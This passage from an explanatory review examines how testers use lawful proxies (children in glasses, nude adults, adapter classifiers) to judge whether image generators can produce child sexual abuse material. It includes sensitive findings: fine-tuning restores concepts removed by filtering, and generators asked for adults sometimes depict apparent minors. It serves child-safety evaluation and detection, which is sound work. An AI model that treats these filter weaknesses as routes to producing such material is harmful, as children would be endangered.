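The name "gatito" might have helped, because it is Spanish for a small cat and the model had already been trained on images of cats. The researchers repeated the test with the letters of the name scrambled. After a first round of fine-tuning, the model could generate the character again and reliably place it in a forest, but it could not reliably give it glasses. More extensive fine-tuning raised the success rate to 85 out of 100.

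The intermediate result is a small counterexample to the argument that a model that can draw two things separately can also draw them together. At that stage the model could draw the character and glasses, and could combine the character with other things, but it often failed to combine these two. The failure was temporary, however, and someone with access to the model's parameters could remove it, so a tester who stopped after the first round would have underestimated what the model could be made to do.

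Creţu and colleagues conclude that even perfect filtering does not withstand fine-tuning. Their evidence is strong for a single character, Sprigatito, but applying it to children takes some judgment. Childhood is a broad category, while Sprigatito always looks much the same, so a model might need more pictures to learn childhood well. But a model trained without images of children would still have been trained on images of adults, who resemble children far more than anything in the tested model's training data resembled Sprigatito. Children could therefore be easier to restore by fine-tuning, and perhaps easier to approximate without it.

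### A generator trained without people

The model trained without pictures of people that Creţu and colleagues cite comes from *GLIDE* (2021). In that paper, Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI described a text-to-image diffusion model that they considered too risky to release without safeguards, partly because people could use it to make convincing fake photographs. They collected several hundred million pictures from the internet, removed those that showed people, along with many violent images and pictures of two hate symbols, and trained a smaller version of the model on the rest.

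Their people detector was more thorough than any of the child detectors. They set it to miss fewer than 1 percent of the pictures with people in them, then ran it on a separate batch of 1,024 pictures. They inspected the ones it had marked as having no people and found none. An earlier version had missed some people in poor light or behind objects, and a better image-recognition component fixed the cases they had noticed.

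A clean batch of that size is encouraging, but it cannot rule out a few misses in every thousand cleared pictures. Across hundreds of millions of pictures, that rate could leave hundreds of thousands with people in them. If so, the model could not learn a usable concept of a person from those scattered examples, since the team's adversarial prompts never produced a recognizable human.

The contrast with the child filter may be due to detection, but it may also be due to what remained in the data. After Creţu and colleagues removed most of the children, their training data still contained millions of pictures of adults, with similar faces, limbs and clothes. Nichol and colleagues' data contained nothing that so closely resembled what they had removed. If this explanation is right, a filter works better when it removes everything that closely resembles the unwanted concept, but this also means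 discarding more of the training data.

Nichol and colleagues found one way around their own filter. When they guided the generator with a second model trained on unfiltered data, it produced some face-like shapes and recognizable expressions. The second model seems to be responsible for most of this, since it did about as well or better when they paired it with another public generator. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the generator's ability to depict people, but the result with Sprigatito suggests that it could.

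### What else the filters removed

Filtering out a concept also removes whatever tends to appear beside it. Creţu and colleagues first checked for damage using a standard measure of image quality, which compares generated pictures with real ones. The filtered models differed significantly from the unfiltered ones in only two of eight comparisons. An average over thousands of pictures can hide a large change in a single subject, so they also chose three subjects that often appear with children and generated 50 pictures of each from every model.

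Filtering made playgrounds much harder to generate for models trained on LAION-Face but not significantly harder for models trained on CC3M. The researchers suspect the filter removed most playground pictures from LAION-Face, because every picture in that dataset contains a face, and a face at a playground is usually a child's. More than half of the pictures in CC3M contain no people, which would have left enough empty playgrounds to learn from.

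Raters also judged mothers to be about 12 years older in pictures from the filtered CC3M model and about 9 years older in pictures from the filtered LAION-Face model. According to Koltermann, the unfiltered models often drew a mother with a baby, and the babies disappeared after filtering. On CC3M this made mothers easier to recognize as adult women, perhaps because the model had a simpler picture to learn. On LAION-Face, pictures of mothers and of women in general more often looked like paintings or other artworks. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they did not measure this.

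Nichol and colleagues found a broader loss of ability when they removed all images of people from the training data. The filtered model drew simple symbols less accurately than a model of the same size trained on the full collection, although the filter had not targeted symbols. It was also much worse at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. They suspect that it drew symbols less accurately because its dataset was smaller. The smaller dataset may also explain the problem with combinations, since variety in the training data helps a model combine concepts. A heavy filter could therefore reduce the risk of an unwanted combination partly by making the model worse at combining concepts in general.

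As a possible remedy, Creţu and colleagues tried filtering each collection with a filter that raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more children. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more like artworks. On CC3M, the new filter caused problems that the old one had not, with fewer recognizable playgrounds and more mothers who looked painted.

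The researchers expect larger datasets to make subjects such as playgrounds easier to generate after filtering, because more pictures of them would remain. They do not expect larger datasets to correct the bias from filtering. If a filter removes pictures of young mothers with babies more often than pictures of older mothers on their own, the remaining pictures will overrepresent older mothers, regardless of the dataset's size.

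## Whether a harmless combination behaves like the illegal one

The experiments with children in glasses are informative about CSAM only if the two combinations are about equally hard for a generator to draw. Creţu and colleagues chose glasses partly because, like nudity, they can affect whether viewers judge the person shown to be a child. But two changes that affect viewers' judgment in similar ways can still differ greatly in how hard they are for a network to draw.

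### What the glasses test leaves out

The researchers counted almost any eyewear as glasses, including goggles and monocles. Because eyewear sits on the face, their test covers only pictures that contain faces. Many of the pictures showed no body, and the bodies that did appear were clothed. Creţu and colleagues note that the test did not cover body poses or images without faces, either of which could matter to offenders.

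Kireev, Creţu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* that the law applies even when the child's face is not visible. A proxy that always shows a face therefore leaves part of the target untested, though its results are easier to judge because people and much age-estimation software rely on faces. Nobody knows whether generators find images without faces easier or harder. Faces are difficult to draw well, so leaving one out might help, but the model then has fewer ways to show how old someone is.

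The experiment also assumed that an offender's model would have learned nudity as well as the test models had learned glasses. That is reasonable for a generator trained on unfiltered web pictures. If the developer removed sexual content from the training data, the glasses test is easier than the target, because the model has learned both concepts the test combines but only one of those the target combines. How much easier depends on the filter. Creţu and colleagues mention a family of open models that other researchers found could still produce explicit content, even though the developers had removed the images rated most explicit.

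### Easier or harder than the target

Glasses change a small part of the picture. Bradley and colleagues' analysis suggests that such combinations are among the easiest, because the model can alter the area around the eyes and leave the rest alone. Age shows in the whole figure, and sexual conduct may involve the whole figure too, so the model cannot give each concept its own region. Adding glasses is therefore probably easier than producing the illegal combination, though the difference may be modest, since generators routinely combine properties that affect the whole picture, such as a subject and a painting style. A tester could try a harmless concept that changes the whole figure, such as a suit of armor, but nobody has established that armor is a better proxy than glasses for how a network handles sexual conduct.

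Another difference is how often the concepts appear together in the training data. Many ordinary photographs show children wearing glasses, but the sexual content in a lawfully assembled dataset shows only adults. When every small object in Okawa and colleagues' training data was a triangle, their network drew triangles even when they asked for small circles. A generator might link sexual content to adulthood in the same way and depict adults whatever the prompt says. This would also make a child wearing glasses easier to generate than the illegal combination.

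The blond hair and glasses experiment is a closer match on this point because its training data excluded the combination. But the data did show glasses with several other hair colors, and this variety seems to help a model separate two concepts. Lawful sexual content lacks comparable variety in age because it includes no one under 18.

Undetected abuse images in the training data would have the opposite effect, because a model could learn the target directly from them. A proxy made of two concepts that never appeared together could then be harder to generate than the target. Developers who do not know what their datasets contain cannot tell which effect is stronger.

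Some combinations also require information that neither concept supplies on its own. A model trained on images of cats and images of glasses still has to infer how glasses would rest on a cat's face. For a child wearing glasses, images of adults in glasses supply nearly all of this information. The illegal combination may require more that is missing, and the model would have to fill the gaps with what it learned from images of adults. The filtered models may have done something similar when they drew children who looked like teenagers.

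Missing information probably makes the target harder to draw accurately, but an inaccurate image can still be illegal. Nobody has measured how much the missing information matters, and most researchers could not lawfully do so.

Most of these differences suggest that glasses are easier than the target. If so, the glasses results overstate how readily the filtered models would produce CSAM, by an unknown amount. Even two harmless combinations can give different results. In the Pokémon experiment, a tester who used the forest as a proxy for the glasses would have reached the wrong conclusion about the partly trained model.

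### When a request for adults produces someone younger

Some testers keep the sexual content and replace the child with an adult. Stability AI does this, and half of the ingredient test requires it. The request is lawful, but the tester does not fully control how old the people in the pictures look.

Göller and Steinebach (2026), in *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, studied how often the people in generated images look too young. They tested six widely used generators that people can run on their own computers. According to a press release from their institute, Fraunhofer SIT's *Unabsichtlich KI-generierte Kinder- und Jugendpornografie* (2026), they generated 400,000 erotic images. Every prompt explicitly asked for adults, either by stating an age or in more general terms. They then used age-estimation software to assess the people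 in the images.

All six generators produced people whom the software classified as minors. The proportion varied by generator, reaching 36 percent, and also by prompt and by the demographic features of the people shown.

The 36 percent figure is not an estimate of how many images were illegal, because an erotic image does not always show sexually explicit conduct, which the US definition of CSAM requires. Age-estimation software also makes mistakes, and these matter most when the requested age is close to 18. If a picture shows someone who looks exactly 20, and the software's estimates are spread around that age with a standard deviation of four years, it would classify the person as a minor about 31 percent of the time.

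The people are invented, so they have no birth dates to check the software's estimates against. Fraunhofer SIT adds that the faces often looked much younger than the bodies, so software that analyzes only faces could give a lower age than a viewer who looks at the whole person. An adult-looking body would not necessarily make the image lawful, because under English law a pseudo-photograph counts as showing a child if that is the predominant impression, even if some of the physical characteristics are those of an adult.

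A lawful test can produce an unlawful image. ATHENE (2026), a German cybersecurity research center that includes Fraunhofer SIT, warns that even unintentional possession can be a crime in Germany. The main US offenses require knowledge, which protects a tester who never noticed the image more than one who saw and kept it.

The risk grows with the number of pictures. If one output in a hundred appears to show a minor, a tester who generates 100 pictures has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one.

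Testers can reduce the risk by asking for people well over 18 and by having software check each picture before anyone views or saves it. Fraunhofer SIT's researchers discuss such automatic checks for companies that run generators. The checks would share the weaknesses of the age-estimation software and might miss people whose faces do not appear.

The study is also evidence about capacity. A generator asked for young adults can depict a minor without joining two distant concepts, because the apparent age only has to be off by a few years. If the software was right about even some of the images, and those images were explicit enough, the generators produced the target imagery without being asked for it. Thorn and All Tech Is Human's guidelines put models that do this in Category 2b. For older teenagers, the target imagery could be easier to produce than a child wearing glasses. The results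 are much weaker evidence about younger children.

### Closer proxies and greater legal risk

Testers can learn more from a proxy that more closely resembles the target, but they are also more likely to break the law by using it. The table compares the proxies discussed so far.

| Proxy | What it shares with the target | What it lacks | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes or furniture | Two concepts in one picture | People | None |
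| Blond adults wearing glasses | People | Children and sexual content | Negligible |
| Children wearing glasses | Children | Sexual content | Low |
| Nude adults | Nudity | Children | Higher, because an adult may look underage |

No lawful proxy can contain both children and sexual content, because the law forbids that combination. A tester can approach the combination from either side but cannot know exactly when an image becomes illegal, since that depends partly on how it strikes the people who judge it.

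In England and Wales, the legal line also depends on how realistic an image is. Mai and colleagues explain that the offense for photorealistic images is based on indecency, which covers erotic poses as well as sexual imagery, while the offense for drawings and other non-photographic images has a different threshold. A photorealistic proxy is the best guide to whether a model can produce photorealistic abuse imagery, but the indecency test is broader, so the tester has less room for error.

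The safest version of the adult proxy is to request people in their sixties, because the generator is very unlikely to produce someone who looks underage. This version is also the least informative, since it reveals little about how the generator behaves near the age of 18.

### A method tested on real illegal adapters

Tests of Gaussian probing, the method described earlier for examining LoRA adapters without generating images, seem to be the closest anyone has come to checking a proxy procedure on real abuse material. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues first tried it on adapters trained on adult sexual content, then on adapters specialized for CSAM (*Evaluation without Generation*, 2026).

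The software starts from arrays of random noise, called probes, uses no prompt, and records the activity in one internal layer at each step. Write *H*ₜ(*ν*ⱼ) for the activity at step *t* when the model starts from probe *ν*ⱼ. In its simplest form, with *m* probes and *T* steps, the method averages all these records:

*Φ* = (1 / *mT*) · Σⱼ Σₜ *H*ₜ(*ν*ⱼ)

The result *Φ* is a list of numbers describing how the model behaves with the adapter attached. A simple classifier learns from labeled examples which lists come from harmful adapters. An adapter changes the model's parameters slightly, and small changes shift the model's internal activity roughly in proportion. Adapters trained on similar content should therefore shift it in similar directions.

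For the lawful trial, the researchers trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult sexual content, with widely varying settings. They compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that read a condensed version of each adapter's raw parameters. Both separated the two groups well. The researchers also tested both methods on adapters trained on unseen datasets to see whether they generalized. The raw-parameter classifier did better for two of the three base models, though further tests suggested it was partly recognizing individual datasets rather than their content.

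The second trial used 126 real adapters specialized for CSAM: 18 for one base model, 34 for another and 74 for the third. Authorized organizations kept the adapters throughout, and the researchers never possessed them. The researchers do not describe how the organizations obtained or verified the adapters, because those details could help people find them. About 1,000 adapters from a public hosting site served as the ordinary and adult-content examples.

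Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adapter, but for two of the base models it also misclassified fewer than 1 percent of the ordinary adapters as CSAM adapters. For the third, where computing and security constraints limited the researchers to 4 probes instead of 512, it misclassified 4.21 percent of the ordinary adapters and 1.90 percent of the adult ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that some of these adult adapters may have been classified correctly, since their makers could have trained them on undetected CSAM.

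The raw-parameter classifier did much worse on the real material. Its AUROC for separating CSAM adapters from the others ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who chose between the two methods using only the lawful trial could easily have picked the wrong one.

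Suriyakumar and colleagues think the raw-parameter classifier struggled because it had to learn from many parameters and few illegal examples. If so, the problem had little to do with abuse imagery, and a lawful trial with only 18 adult-content adapters might have revealed it. A good proxy test therefore has to match the real task's conditions, including the number of examples, as well as its content.

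In each round of the trial, the researchers trained the classifier on some of the CSAM adapters and tested it on others. The procedure worked, but the classifier needed real examples to learn from. The trial therefore does not show that a classifier trained only on lawful adapters would recognize illegal ones, which matters to anyone without an authorized partner to supply real examples.

The perfect detection rate also comes from small samples. If the 18 adapters for the first base model were a random sample of all such adapters, a method that caught only 85 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all 18. The researchers say they do not claim near-perfect detection in actual use.

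False accusations would matter more on a large site, where harmful adapters may be a tiny minority. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are CSAM adapters, and the method catches them all but also flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 1,100 uploads, and only about one in eleven would be a CSAM adapter. The flags would still help investigators decide which uploads to check first, but they would be a poor basis for automatic accusations.

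The conflict between gathering information and staying within the law affected even this method, which generates no images. Other researchers improve similar methods by adjusting the random probes until they separate the groups as well as possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this because adjusted probes might lead a model toward producing CSAM, and the adjustment itself might count as intent to produce it. They also rejected an earlier method that generates no images but needs a few example images of the target, which would be illegal to use.

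### Apparent age as a proxy

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at AISI tried to avoid using illegal adapters by training a classifier on harmless ones that differed in how old the people in the training pictures looked. They regard apparent age as the closest substitute they could test legally and ethically. The method uses the adapter's file without running the generator.

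An adapter works by adding a grid of numbers, *ΔW*, to some of the generator's layers. In a simplified account, an adapter trained on one subject makes a change of this form:

*ΔW* · *x* = *γ* · (*a* · *x*) · *w*

Here *x* is the layer's input, *a* is the pattern in the input that activates the adapter, *γ* is the adapter's strength, and *w* is the direction in which it pushes the layer's output. The input determines how hard the adapter pushes, but the push is always along *w*. Real adapters are more complicated, so the researchers used a standard calculation to find the strongest output direction in each layer, then joined these directions into one list as input to a classifier.

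The researchers hope that *w* reflects the subject of the training pictures. To test this, they trained 957 adapters on seven kinds of subject, including birds, textures and artificially generated faces, and compared their method with Gaussian probing. The scores in the table are AUROC averaged over the categories.

| | Reading the adapter's file | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the generator | No | Yes, on random noise |
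| Telling child, youth and adult faces apart | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Telling all seven subjects apart | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Real CSAM adapters | No test | Detected all 126 |

Combining the two methods raised the score for all seven subjects to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each method seems to detect something the other misses.

The researchers also applied the age classifier to 627 adapters unrelated to age. Its confidence should have been low for all of them, since a classifier that confidently assigned ages to adapters for birds or furniture would be useless to a hosting site. It never gave any age group a probability above 70 percent.

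In another test, the researchers trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, with children making up 10 to 90 percent. The classifier gave "child" a higher probability as the share of children rose, even though its training data had included no mixtures. Africa and colleagues take this as evidence that a detector trained on a lawful substitute can recognize content closer to the target.

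The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the classifier can tell when an adapter's training pictures contained many children, even if they also contained adults. None of the mixtures contained sexual content, and an adapter for illustrating children's books should also receive a high score. A hosting site would need a second detector for sexual content and would have to decide what to infer when both gave a positive result, which could come from a CSAM adapter or from one trained on two unrelated sets of lawful pictures. The ingredient test relies on the same inference from separate ingredients, but about a model's abilities instead of an adapter's training pictures.

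How an adapter is made also affects how well its subject can be recognized. When the researchers trained adapters to conceal their subject in ordinary use, the score for recovering the age group fell from 1.00 to 0.83, although children remained the easiest group to recognize. This makes Mai and colleagues' concern that offenders may customize models in ways that proxies do not reproduce a practical one. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee success on real CSAM adapters, which may vary more than the single-subject adapters they tested.

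Reading the file may have a legal advantage over Gaussian probing. According to Mai and colleagues, data that can be converted into a visual image counts as CSAM under US Justice Department guidance. Gaussian probing never turns its data into a picture, but it runs the process that normally leads to one, so a cautious lawyer might ask how far the process went and what the software kept. Reading the file doesn't raise that question because it never runs the generator. However, Mai and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a model's parameters could count as convertible data. If they did, that would affect anyone who held an illegal adapter to examine it.

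### Why adapter tests do not measure a general model

Both methods are designed to infer an adapter's training data, which is different from its capacity. Suriyakumar and colleagues define a harmful adapter as one that its maker trained directly on images from the harmful category. But a badly made adapter trained on CSAM might still produce very little of it, while an adapter trained on lawful pictures might give a base model an ingredient it lacked. The definition also leaves out capacities that arise from combining adapters or merging models. Mai and colleagues consider measuring each component's contribution to such a combined ability an open problem.

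Either method would be difficult to extend to general-purpose models, for which Suriyakumar and colleagues expect scale and the supply of labels to be bigger obstacles than they were for adapters. Researchers can compare an adapter with many others made for the same base model, but a general model learned a vast number of concepts at once and has no earlier version without them for comparison. Training a classifier would also require many general models already labeled as able or unable to produce CSAM. There are far fewer general models than adapters, and labeling them reliably would require the direct tests the method is supposed to avoid.

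No published study appears to have compared the glasses proxy, or any other substitute combination, with a general model's ability to produce CSAM. Creţu and colleagues' models would suit this comparison because each filtered model has an unfiltered counterpart. Authorized testers could measure how much the filter increased the number of attempts needed for a child wearing glasses, then do the same for the target. The proxy could be useful even if the target took more attempts with both models, provided the filter increased the attempts needed for each combination by a similar factor.

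## What a tester may conclude from a pass or a fail

Without that comparison, a tester still has to judge how much can be inferred about the proxy from a batch of images, and about the target from the proxy.

### How many attempts are enough

Let *r* be the probability that a single attempt produces the proxy content. An attempt then comes to nothing with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* independent attempts all come to nothing with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

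1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues used this formula to calculate the attempt counts in their study of children in glasses. One filtered model needed 12 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success, so *r* was about 0.22. A tester who stopped at ten images would have seen no child in glasses about 8 percent of the time, and might have passed a model that produces children in glasses in more than a fifth of its images.

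A tester who sees no successes can also use the formula to put an upper limit on the true rate, because a long run of failures would be unlikely if that rate were high.

| Attempts without a success | Rates the tester can rule out with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

For more than about 30 attempts, 3 divided by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit. At this confidence level, the limit will sometimes be wrong. If 100 models each produced the proxy content in exactly 1 percent of attempts, about five of them would get through 299 attempts without producing it.

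These limits hold only for the version tested and the prompts used. They also hold only if the attempts are independent, which depends on how the tester picks the prompts. Suppose half the prompts on a list never work and the other half work 44 percent of the time, for an average of 22 percent. A tester who draws a prompt at random for each of ten images will see no success about 8 percent of the time, as before, but one who draws a single prompt and runs it ten times will see no success about half the time.

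A test also rules out less if the software checking the pictures misses some successes. If the software recognizes the proxy content in only 80 percent of the pictures that contain it, 299 attempts without a detected success rule out success rates above 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent.

Sampling alone could hardly show that a closed model meets Creţu and colleagues' 20-year standard. If making and checking an image takes five seconds, an offender could make about 126 million images in 20 years, so the success rate would have to be below about 1 in 42 million to meet the standard. To rule out a higher rate, the tester would also have to make 126 million images without a success. The tester and the offender always need the same number of images, because both numbers come from setting (1 − *r*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. A company could finish sooner by spreading the work over many machines, but offenders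 could do the same.

### From the proxy to the target

Knowing exactly how often a model produces the proxy content doesn't establish whether it can produce the target. Here, a model is "capable" if, unmodified, it can produce the target in response to some prompt, and it "fails" the proxy test if it produces the proxy content. A tester can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a model is capable from three numbers: the probability the tester assigned before the test, how often capable models fail the test, and how often incapable models fail it.

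Nobody knows these numbers for any CSAM proxy. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical study of AI testing, says that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to determine. The law makes this even harder for CSAM. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose the tester starts with a probability of 0.7 that the model can produce the target. Out of 1,000 such models, 700 would be capable and 300 would not. The tester can use an easy proxy, which many incapable models would pass, or a hard proxy, which many capable models would fail.

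| | Easy proxy | Hard proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models that fail | 665 of 700 (95%) | 350 of 700 (50%) |
| Incapable models that fail | 150 of 300 (50%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Probability of capacity after a fail | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Probability of capacity after a pass | 0.19 | 0.55 |

With the easy proxy, 815 models fail, and 665 of them are capable, which gives 0.82. Of the 185 that pass, only 35 are capable, which gives 0.19. In general, if *p* is the starting probability, *s* the share of capable models that fail and *f* the share of incapable models that fail, then

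*P*(capable | fail) = *s* · *p* / [*s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)]

and the formula for a pass replaces *s* with 1 − *s* and *f* with 1 − *f*.

An easy proxy is informative mainly when the model passes, and a hard proxy mainly when it fails. A tester therefore needs to know at least roughly whether a proxy is easier or harder than the target before deciding how much weight to give the result. A child wearing glasses is probably easier to draw than the target, for the reasons given in the previous section. If so, the ability of Creţu and colleagues' filtered models to draw one should raise the probability that they could produce CSAM only modestly.

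Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests, and many summarize a result by its likelihood ratio. Here, that is the share of capable models that get a result divided by the share of incapable models that get it. A fail has a ratio of 1.9 on the easy proxy and 10 on the hard one, while a pass has a ratio of 0.1 on the easy proxy and 0.53 on the hard one. *The accuracy of diagnostic ultrasound imaging for musculoskeletal soft tissue pathology*, a medical review, counts ratios above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence, so the two most informative results, a fail on the hard proxy and a pass on the easy one, are borderline.

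*Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of tests for a brain condition, reports that likelihood ratios depend little on how common a disease is. If the same were true of image generators, authorized testers could measure a proxy's ratios once on a group of models, and other testers could combine the published ratios with their own starting probability that a model has the capacity.

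The tester's conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability. If a tester began at 0.1, perhaps because the developer had filtered the training data heavily, a fail on the hard proxy would raise the probability only to 0.53. A pass on the easy proxy would lower a starting probability of 0.95 only to 0.66. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* warns doctors against the rule of thumb that a negative result from a sensitive test rules out a disease, because the rule ignores how common the disease is.

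The number of attempts also matters. The example assumes that the tester always finds the proxy content if the model can produce it. If such a model instead produces it in 22 percent of attempts and the tester makes only three, the tester would miss it almost half the time, and a pass on the easy proxy would lower 0.7 only to about 0.61.

Running several proxies helps less than multiplying their ratios would suggest. If a model failed both proxies in the example, multiplying the two ratios would raise the probability from 0.7 to 0.98. If it failed the easy one and passed the hard one, the results would cancel out and leave the probability at 0.7. But multiplying is valid only if, among capable models and among incapable ones, the result on one proxy does not help predict the result on the other. A generator that combines concepts poorly will probably do poorly on many combinations, so a second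 proxy that closely resembles the first adds little.

A pass on the easy proxy is the most reassuring result in the example, yet it leaves a 0.19 probability that the model is capable. At the 100-to-1 ratio of harms from the earlier example, a developer should restrict any model whose probability exceeds about 0.01. For a pass to lower the probability from 0.7 to that level, about 99.8 percent of capable models would have to fail the easy proxy, assuming that half of incapable models still failed it. To establish that figure with 95 percent confidence, a tester would have to try the proxy on more than a thousand models known to be capable and see every one fail.

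### When a refusal is not incapacity

The arithmetic so far assumes that every request reaches the generator, but on a public service many do not. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A system that refuses may still have the capability in that sense. For abuse imagery, "reliably" sets the standard too high, because an offender can discard any number of failed pictures.

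OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* shows how much a service's filters can hide. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce content that breaks its policies. For sexual content, one of the two new models gave a safe image for 10.4 percent of the prompts, the safeguards blocked 89.1 percent, and an unsafe image got through for 0.52 percent.

The 89.1 percent combines requests that never produced a picture with pictures that a filter withheld. A correctly withheld picture proves that the model produced something forbidden, but a request refused at the start gives no evidence of what the model can produce. The published figures are therefore useful evidence about the service but do not measure the model's capacity. OpenAI limits the findings to a fixed set of prompts and the particular models and safeguards it tested.

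A harmless picture does not prove that a model cannot produce abuse imagery, either. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) studied everyday objects and art styles and found that a model that no longer shows a concept in response to ordinary prompts may still be able to produce it.

Testers should leave refused requests out of the attempt count when they estimate what a model can do. If a service refuses 250 of 299 requests and the other 49 all fail, the tester can rule out only success rates above about 6 percent for the model. Counting all 299 would wrongly lower that limit to about 1 percent. The prompts that got through may also be the mildest, which would make the result even less informative.

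A proxy can also mislead a tester about a service's filters. A request for a child wearing glasses contains nothing sexual, so a filter designed to stop sexual images of children should let it through. If the service draws the picture, that doesn't show it would release the target. A service that bans all nudity may refuse a request for a nude adult under that rule, without using its child-safety filter. The tester would learn that the nudity rule works, but not whether the service would catch an image that got around it.

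For a closed model, the developer can avoid much of this confusion by testing without filters. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper on how regulators should treat AI evaluations, suggests that testers can make up for not knowing every attack if they have more access than attackers will, such as permission to fine-tune the model and a version without safety training. If testers with that access still cannot produce the proxy, users who can only type prompts are less likely to succeed.

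Testers of open-weight models do not have that advantage, because anyone who downloads the model has the same access. Fine-tuning undid most of the effect of filtering in Creţu and colleagues' models, so if "capable" includes what a model can do after fine-tuning, almost every general-purpose generator may be capable. A pass for the released version is therefore weak evidence about modified copies, even if the tester made thousands of images.

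### What each result supports

A proxy test can end in four main ways. In the table, a model fails the ingredient test if it can depict both ingredients and passes if it cannot depict one or both.

| Result | Strongest justified claim | Tempting claim that the result does not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the ingredient test | The model has both ingredients, so people should presume that it can produce CSAM unless there is good evidence that it cannot | Testers found that the model can produce CSAM |
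| Passed the ingredient test | The tested version lacks something it would normally need, as far as the tester could find | Nobody can use the model to make CSAM |
| Produced the substitute combination | The model can draw this pair of concepts together, and any filter meant to prevent that has failed | The model would produce CSAM about as often |
| Did not produce the substitute combination | For these methods and this version, the rate is below a stated limit | The model cannot combine children with sexual content |

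If a model **fails the ingredient test**, the presumption that it is capable rests mostly on what researchers know about generators in general. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 99 percent of capable models and 90 percent of incapable ones can depict both ingredients. Failing the test then raises the probability that the model is capable only from 0.7 to 0.72. A developer deciding whether to release the model may still act on the presumption, since the starting probability was high.

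A tester would need evidence that the particular model combines concepts well to say more about it. Thorn and All Tech Is Human attached this condition to their version of the test. A substitute-combination test could supply some of that evidence.

How reassuring it is when a model **passes the ingredient test** depends on which ingredient is missing. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a model's inability to do a proxy task is good evidence of safety only if the dangerous task requires the ability to do the proxy task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an outline for arguing that an AI system lacks dangerous hacking abilities, sets a similar condition for its proxy tasks.

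The ability to depict children meets that condition exactly, because every image of the target contains a child. The ability to depict nude adults nearly meets it, but a model trained on undetected abuse images might have learned the target directly, and English law also covers erotic poses that need not involve nudity. A model that cannot depict children is therefore somewhat more reassuring than one that cannot depict nude adults, provided the tests were equally thorough.

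A thorough test for children has to count teenagers as well as young children, because many of the children that Creţu and colleagues' filtered models drew looked like teenagers. The tester should also count people who appear to be minors in pictures that were meant to show adults. Even if an open-weight model passes a thorough test, someone can still add the missing concept later.

One picture of the substitute combination is enough to show that the model can draw the pair, if the judges are right about what the picture shows. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a success conclusively establishes an ability, but that it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings. To claim that the model also *combined* the concepts, a tester has to know that the training data contained no examples of the pair.

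A tester cannot infer the success rate for the target from the success rate for the proxy. If a model draws a child in glasses in 22 percent of attempts, that is no reason to expect it to produce the target in 22 percent of attempts, or at any other particular rate.

If the model does not produce the substitute combination, the tester should check that it can draw each concept separately before concluding anything, since it may just be bad at drawing glasses. The tester should also run the same prompts on a model known to produce the combination. Creţu and colleagues used their unfiltered models for this, and a poor result from those models would have meant that the prompts or the training were at fault.

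If both checks succeed, a long run of failures is good evidence that those prompts rarely or never produce the combination. Other methods may still produce it, since Park and colleagues found abilities in small networks that ordinary requests did not bring out. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI testing, observes that the strength of a claim that a model lacks an ability depends on how hard testers tried to find it.

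### What a test report should disclose

Many disagreements about these results come from assumptions that the tester never stated. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish the assumptions behind an evaluation, justify them and submit them to outside experts. When a developer cannot justify an assumption, Barnett and Thiergart consider it inappropriate to draw conclusions beyond the specific tests. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a score is evidence of an ability only if the tester has a theory of what having that ability means. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers document and justify their choices.

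Neither proposal was written for image generators, but both suit proxy tests well, because the inference to the target depends so heavily on assumptions. A report on a proxy test should give at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, which filters were on, and any adapters or fine-tuning the testers used
- the proxy, the testers' reasons for thinking it easier or harder than the target, and whether the training data contained examples of the combination
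- the number of prompts, how the testers chose them, the number of attempts and how many requests reached the model
- the number of successes, or the upper limit on the rate if there were none
- who or what judged the pictures, what counted as a success, and how often the judges disagreed or made mistakes
- the results for each concept separately, and for a comparison model that can produce the combination
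- the time, computing power and access the testers had, and the main methods they did not try

Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to make developers disclose whether they filtered CSAM from their training data. To interpret a proxy test, readers also need to know whether the developer removed lawful sexual content or ordinary pictures of children, and roughly how much the filter missed. They could then judge which material an offender would still have to supply.

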